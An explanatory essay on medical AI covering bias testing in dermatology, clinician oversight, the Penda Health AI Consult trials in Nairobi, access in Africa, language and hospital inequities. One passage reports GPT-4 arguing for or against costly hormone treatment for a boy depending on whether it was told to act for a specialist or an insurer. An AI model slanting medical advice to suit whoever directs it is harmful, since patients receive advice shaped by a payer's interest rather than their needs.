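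Such tests can help a buyer choose between models. Ansari and colleagues cite a test in which the share of answers free of debunked ideas about race ranged from 22 to 76 percent, depending on the model.

But Kohane goes too far when he says nobody can measure doctors' biases. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, found 16 studies that compared how accurately doctors or medical students diagnose skin disease on dark and light skin. In one of the largest experiments of this kind, *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Groh, Badri, Daneshjou and colleagues collected 14,261 sets of diagnoses from 1,118 people, most of them dermatologists and primary-care doctors, and found that accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin.

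When the photograph showed cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer, dermatologists were also less likely to order a biopsy if the skin was dark, a potentially dangerous difference. Most of the analysis rests on ten images per person, which makes it hard to score individual doctors reliably, but a medical school can decide what to teach without individual scores.

Doctors' biases may also be easier to change than Kohane allows. Primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that experience with more varied patients, or at least more varied photographs, could help.

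The larger problem is that biases may go unmeasured even when they are easy to measure. In the same conversation, Goldberg asked Lee whether the big AI companies were monitoring their models for harm. Lee replied that the best evaluation available when they wrote the book was a score on the medical licensing exams, and that evaluation "hasn't gotten that much deeper in the last two years". Lee's answer weakens the case for Kohane's optimism, especially because Lee is a senior executive at one of those companies.

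Kohane has proposed MedLog, which would record the context of each medical decision, the data and the exact version of the AI, much as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. "What we cannot measure, we cannot regulate," he said. With such records, a hospital could compare the advice that different groups of patients received, instead of relying on invented cases. But somebody would have to pay for the analysis. Pierson and colleagues doubt that markets will adequately reward tools for underserved patients, and recommend that governments use research funding and purchasing to encourage them. Testing for bias probably needs public support for the same reason.

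If an AI system is easy to change, people can add a bias as well as remove one, as another of Kohane's stories shows. He and his colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a short boy with low but measurable growth hormone should receive hormone treatment, which costs tens of thousands of dollars a year. GPT-4 argued for treatment when they told it to act as a hormone specialist, and against it when they told it to work for the insurer. Kohane warned that companies will build business plans around steering these systems.

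### The human in the loop

Lee wanted clinicians to review GPT-4's diagnoses. They may well catch an impossible diagnosis, but bias is harder to spot when reviewing one patient at a time, and the ratings of Med-PaLM 2 suggest that even experts overlook some false statements about race.

The reviewer also has biases, and the experiment by Groh and colleagues shows how these biases can combine with AI. Its design resembles Lee's other suggestion, in which the doctor goes first. Participants looked at a photograph of a skin disease and gave up to three possible diagnoses. An image classifier then suggested one, and participants could make it their first choice, add it to their list or ignore it.

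The classifier was about equally accurate on all skin tones. One version was right 47 percent of the time. The researchers raised the other to 84 percent by secretly correcting many of its mistakes, to simulate future systems.

Without AI help, dermatologists included the right disease among their diagnoses 38 percent of the time and primary-care doctors 19 percent. The scores are low partly because the doctors had only a photograph and couldn't question or examine the patient. The AI's suggestions improved the accuracy of both groups by more than a third, but they made primary-care doctors' accuracy gap between light and dark skin wider.

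AI can improve diagnosis for both groups of patients and still widen the gap between them. Suppose that primary-care doctors correctly diagnose 20 percent of cases on light skin and 16 percent on dark skin, which roughly fits the study's average and its gap of four points. If AI raises both figures by a third, they become 26.7 and 21.3 percent, and the gap grows to 5.3 points. In every 1,000 patients from each group, that means 67 more correct diagnoses on light skin and 53 more on dark skin. To close the gap, accuracy on dark skin would have to rise by two-thirds while accuracy on light skin rose by a third.

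These figures are illustrative, not the study's results with AI help. Daneshjou told Lee that the gap also widened because the doctors trusted the AI more often when the patient had white skin, even though the researchers had said it was fair. She said that even a perfectly fair AI will not solve the problem "if you have a biased human".

Kohane argues that we should compare AI with medicine as it is now, not with an ideal. By that standard, the AI in the example above is still worth using, because patients with dark skin are better off than before. But a hospital that tested only the classifier would have found it fair and stopped there. Daneshjou wants researchers to study the doctor and the AI together and see whether the combination reduces disparities.

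Even that test may make doctors look better than they are, because people are more careful when they know someone is watching. Kohane suspects that trials of AI note-taking showed no time savings because the doctors knew they were being watched and checked every note meticulously. Once that attention is gone, he said, doctors use such tools "with much less inspection". If he is right, the human check that Lee relies on will be weaker in an ordinary clinic than in the studies that support it.

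## Access for poor, rural and non-English-speaking patients

Lee and his coauthors wanted medical AI to reach as many people as possible, including those with no health care. The best field evidence in this section comes from clinics in Nairobi, where an AI assistant improved clinicians' notes, but a randomised trial found no clear benefit to patients' recovery. Those patients already had a clinic to go to, so we can learn little from the results about people who have no care. Lee has said very little about language. Two people on his podcast worried that AI mostly helps well-funded hospitals and better-off patients in the United States. This is plausible, but neither gave figures.

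### Safety and access in the book

In the May 2025 episode he made with colleagues, Lee read aloud a passage from the book's chapter on safety about "how to ensure maximal safety and also maximum access". According to the passage, AI needs guardrails, but safety measures must not put its benefits out of reach of many people who could use them.

If a clinician must check every AI diagnosis, people without a clinician can't use AI to get a diagnosis. Dropping the rule would give them access but remove the main protection against a wrong answer.

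Lee and his co-authors did not work out how to regulate this. Lee told Laura Adams, a senior adviser at the National Academy of Medicine, that "we didn't have ideas", so they published a conversation with GPT-4 about regulation instead. By 2025 he had also noticed that current rules mostly assume a trained professional will use a medical device, and he thought the risks were wider when consumers use AI themselves.

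One reason to accept some risk is that AI could reach people who have no health care. In the coauthors' discussion published by Microsoft Research, Goldberg recalled a point from Greg Moore, whom the book cites, that half of the planet has no health care but people overwhelmingly have mobile phones. AI could therefore connect them to the world's medical knowledge, which she said "could certainly do some good".

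That modest conclusion is probably right. A parent can use a phone to learn how to prevent dehydration in a child with diarrhoea, or when a fever needs urgent care, but a phone can't supply an antibiotic or perform a caesarean. Access depends on the type of phone too. Adams was also excited about access, but she spoke of "anyone with a smartphone", a smaller group than everyone with a phone.

### Gates's comparison with nothing

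Bill Gates made a stronger version of the argument in June 2025, in a Microsoft Research podcast episode that also featured the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck. Lee had said that AI perhaps shouldn't take over doctors' notes completely, because writing them makes doctors think about the patient. Gates agreed for now, but said the trade-off depends on the situation. In Africa, he said, most people never meet a doctor, so AI advice is extremely valuable "because you're comparing it to nothing". He expected low-income countries to have to be "more radical" than any rich country, partly because donors had withdrawn so much money.

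Gates did not claim that the technology was ready. His foundation's pilots mostly dealt with narrow situations, such as pregnancy or symptoms of infection, or helped health workers do their jobs. He hoped that patients would eventually have something like a doctor who understands local conditions.

Lee mostly asked questions about access. He wondered whether "a different regulatory environment" might make some of this easier in Africa, since the world hasn't worked out whether or how to regulate an AI that diagnoses or prescribes. Later he asked whether underserved parts of the world would need specially trained models. After the interview, he told listeners that the idea of giving people there access to expert medical knowledge was "both inspiring and amazing". He never said that looser rules would be acceptable or that a poor tool is better than none.

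Gates's comparison is fair for someone with no other source of care. A tool that usually gives good advice will probably help more people than it harms. But bad advice can be worse than none. A man with chest pain who would have travelled to a distant hospital may stay at home if a chatbot tells him he has indigestion.

Many patients, though, would get some care without AI. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But in Kenya and many other countries, clinical officers with a three-year diploma often provide primary care. The paper also cites an estimate that 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already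 reached the health system. To help those people, AI has to improve the care they get from a clinician. Gates's argument better fits the other 40 percent, who hadn't reached the health system.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, mostly in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes during a visit. The current version shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read and acknowledge a red warning but can reject the advice.

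*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Doctors who didn't know which visits involved AI rated a sample of 5,666 records and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

The tool prevented many errors, but error rates were high to begin with and remained high. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 55% to 48%.

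OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Those doctors saw only the written record, and the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8 percent in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

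Achieving the benefit also took a lot of work. In the first month, clinicians with the tool resolved only slightly more of the serious problems it found than colleagues who couldn't see its warnings. Penda then coached them individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. Penda already had electronic records and a team working on quality. An earlier system without AI, based on simple decision trees, had helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year, alongside other improvements. That system covered only some common conditions, but a clinic with little money might do well to start with one like it.

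The trial by Agweyu and colleagues is a better test of whether patients benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

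Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the group without AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, though a modest one remains possible. Its sample was only large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent.

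AI did improve the notes, which more often contained an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Using the model cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents it seemed to save on antibiotics. The four cents don't cover computers, software or training, but the model's price alone need not keep a poor clinic from using it.

Better notes may have failed to improve recovery because few patients in either group did badly. Clinicians also often disregarded good advice. Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,000 responses that had triggered red warnings and judged 92 percent of the responses definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20 percent of cases and partly in another 57 percent. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was justified in just 28 percent of cases. Lee's human in the loop can therefore also block good advice.

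The clinicians also accepted some of the AI's bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version that clinicians had to choose to consult. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8 percent), and 67 of those recommendations appeared wholly or partly in the final notes. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed.

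But the clinicians' own first notes raised safety concerns in 37 percent of cases, and the AI helped remove a risk in 118 cases. On these figures, the tool probably did more good than harm. It would have done better if clinicians had rejected more of its bad advice and accepted more of the good.

### Local knowledge and Horizon 1000

The Kenyan work partly answers Lee's question about specially trained models. Penda used a general model, and reviewers found that 99 percent of its responses in the safety review were consistent with local guidelines. For the current version, Penda also added a summary of relevant guidelines to the model's instructions.

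Some mistakes came from a lack of local knowledge. The model read "FGC" as female genital circumcision, but the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although slightly lower readings are normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. A clinic can correct such errors with better instructions, but someone who knows the area has to find them.

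The Kenyan trial of AI Consult is relevant to Lee's question about regulation. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit, but the trial still needed approval from an ethics committee, two counties and the national science commission, and an independent board monitored safety. A company that offers a chatbot directly to patients might face none of these checks.

Penda's patients also had more access to care than the people Gates described. They lived in or near a large city, and insurance covered more than half of the visits in the 2025 study. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) planned a study closer to Gates's case. They would record consultations by community health workers in two Rwandan districts and examine whether a model could improve referrals and treatment plans. These workers often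 have no formal clinical training, so good advice could help them more, but they are also less able to spot a mistake.

OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* describes a much larger project, a $50 million commitment with the Gates Foundation to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. The partners announced it in January 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026). In July, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described a pilot in Rwanda, with plans to reach 1,000 clinics. The budget averages $50,000 per clinic, but part of it is technology and technical support.

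Gates wants AI introduced quickly in Africa, warning in allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) that health inequalities will deepen if the continent gets it only after richer countries have benefited. The Kenyan results support early trials more than a rapid rollout, because careful implementation mattered so much and the benefit to patients remains uncertain.

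Patients also need funding for ordinary care, because a clinic may no longer be able to afford a drug that an AI system correctly recommends. Bishop (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* that the foundation will spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI for health workers, farmers and teachers. But its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said AI efficiencies can't make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

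### Language

Lee has said very little about the subject, apart from noting in 2023 that GPT-4 works in many languages. In the 2025 episode, Gates said that developers need to teach models African languages and dialects. He called this "very straightforward" because it takes little extra training time. Lee did not pursue the point.

Gates may be underestimating the work. Developers also have to collect good text and speech in each language, and find people who can check the medical answers. If a language has little medical writing, a model has to apply knowledge it learned mostly in other languages. It might misinterpret the patient's description, or reach the right answer but explain it badly.

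Researchers can test for this with a kind of swap test, changing only the language. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave six models 30 real patients' cases in English and Polish. They used back-translation, translating the text back into its original language to check that the meaning hadn't changed, since a bad translation could otherwise look like bad medical reasoning. But models have a great deal of Polish writing to learn from, so equal results in Polish and English would not show that a model works well in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language.

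The Penda studies avoid most of this problem because AI Consult reads the notes of a clinician who has already listened to the patient and put the complaint into medical terms. A patient who uses a chatbot alone has no such help. In tests by Gourabathina and colleagues, models gave worse advice even in English when the text contained typos of the kind a person with limited English might make.

Goldberg told Lee that AI can also translate hospital discharge instructions into a patient's native language "instantly" and "beautifully", though she cited no test of accuracy. She guessed that this was happening a lot without much notice.

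A fluent translation can still repeat an error in the original. Daneshjou told Lee that when her daughter broke an arm, the visit summary gave the wrong dose of Tylenol. Daneshjou noticed because she is a doctor, and ChatGPT also found the error when she asked it to look for mistakes. A parent without medical training could ask for the same check in their own language, but would find it harder to judge the reply.

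### Well-funded hospitals and everyone else

Adams told Lee and colleagues that when she first encountered these models, she worried about widening "a digital divide that already was a chasm". She contrasted well-resourced hospitals, usually in cities, that serve well-resourced patients with an inner-city hospital in Chicago, a rural hospital in Nebraska and a community health centre in Mississippi. She reasoned that a hospital needs good governance to use AI, including people who can choose a tool and keep checking it.

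Lee replied that scepticism about new technology in health care was "very well-earned". He said people often hope that technology will reduce bias, but it often seems to increase it. This concession answered only part of Adams's point. She had mentioned biased training data, but a hospital in Nebraska could have an unbiased model and still have no one to run it. Lee did not say what would help such a hospital, and moved on to Adams's work on a code of conduct.

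Kohane's account of hospital finances makes the divide more believable. He said hospitals pay for AI note-taking themselves because insurers don't pay them more for using it, and that many large health systems are losing money. Lee had expected health systems to refuse to pay and admitted he had been wrong so far. Some hospitals do pay, but poorer ones may still be unable to.

There may be a second divide among hospitals that buy AI. A rich hospital can test a model on its own patients and stop using it if it performs badly, while a poor one may lack the staff to do this and have to trust the seller. Penda's coaching and constant monitoring suggest how much difference such staff can make.

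Nobody in the episode said how many hospitals of each kind use AI or test it for bias. Vardit Ravitsky, who heads the Hastings Center for Bioethics, told Lee she saw no one collecting information on which tools health systems buy, what principles they follow or what results they get. Without that information, a regulator can't tell which hospitals need help.

### Which patients use it

Goldberg raised the same worry about patients, telling Lee that AI was probably "exacerbating inequity" because only better-connected and better-off people were using it for their health. This was an informed guess, since she had also complained that no one was studying how the population uses AI. Lee did not respond and went on to how consumers' questions differ from doctors'.

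Kohane agreed with her, but his example complicates the argument. He said some Harvard professors pay at least $5,000 to $10,000 a year for a concierge doctor, who gives paying members easier access, so some of the people with the most money are buying more time with a human. He had just described patients who face a six-month wait for an appointment and ask AI about a rash instead. People may therefore use AI because they can't get care, even if the better educated among them start first.

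Counting users by income would help show who benefits from chatbots, but it wouldn't be enough, because patients may use them differently. A wealthy patient may use a chatbot to prepare for an appointment, while a poor one may use it instead of an appointment. A good or bad answer could therefore affect the poor patient more.

Kohane also described what he called an expert paradox. He thinks narrow, highly paid tasks, such as reading a heart ultrasound, are the easiest for AI to take over, and the broad work of a primary care doctor is the hardest. If he is right, AI may be slowest to help in primary care, where he sees the worst shortage.

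### The code of conduct

The National Academy of Medicine's AI code of conduct, which Adams leads, addresses some of these problems. Her team compared at least 60 existing sets of principles and guidelines and found that few made human health the priority or dealt with monitoring AI after its introduction. The academy published a draft for public comment in April 2024. The code has a set of principles and six shorter commitments, which Adams wants people to be able to recall when they have to decide quickly.

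One of the code's aims is the "equitable distribution of risks and benefits", which Adams linked to her concern about well-resourced organisations. A company would fail to meet this aim if it tested a tool on patients in poor clinics and then sold it only to rich hospitals. Under the code, people affected by AI should also be partners at every stage of its development and have the power to change decisions. Patient advocates helped develop the code.

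The code is voluntary, and Adams said she didn't expect everyone to adopt it in full. She wants organisations to use it as a reference when they write their own. It could be especially useful to a small hospital with no ethicist or AI team, which would otherwise have to start from nothing. But the hospital would still have to pay for staff to put the principles into practice.

Lee praised the code's "inclusivity and thoughtfulness". He said he had worked with Adams at the academy "for a while" and knew both her and Ravitsky, who sits on the committee developing the code, mainly through work there. He described Adams as leading the effort and did not present himself as one of the code's authors.
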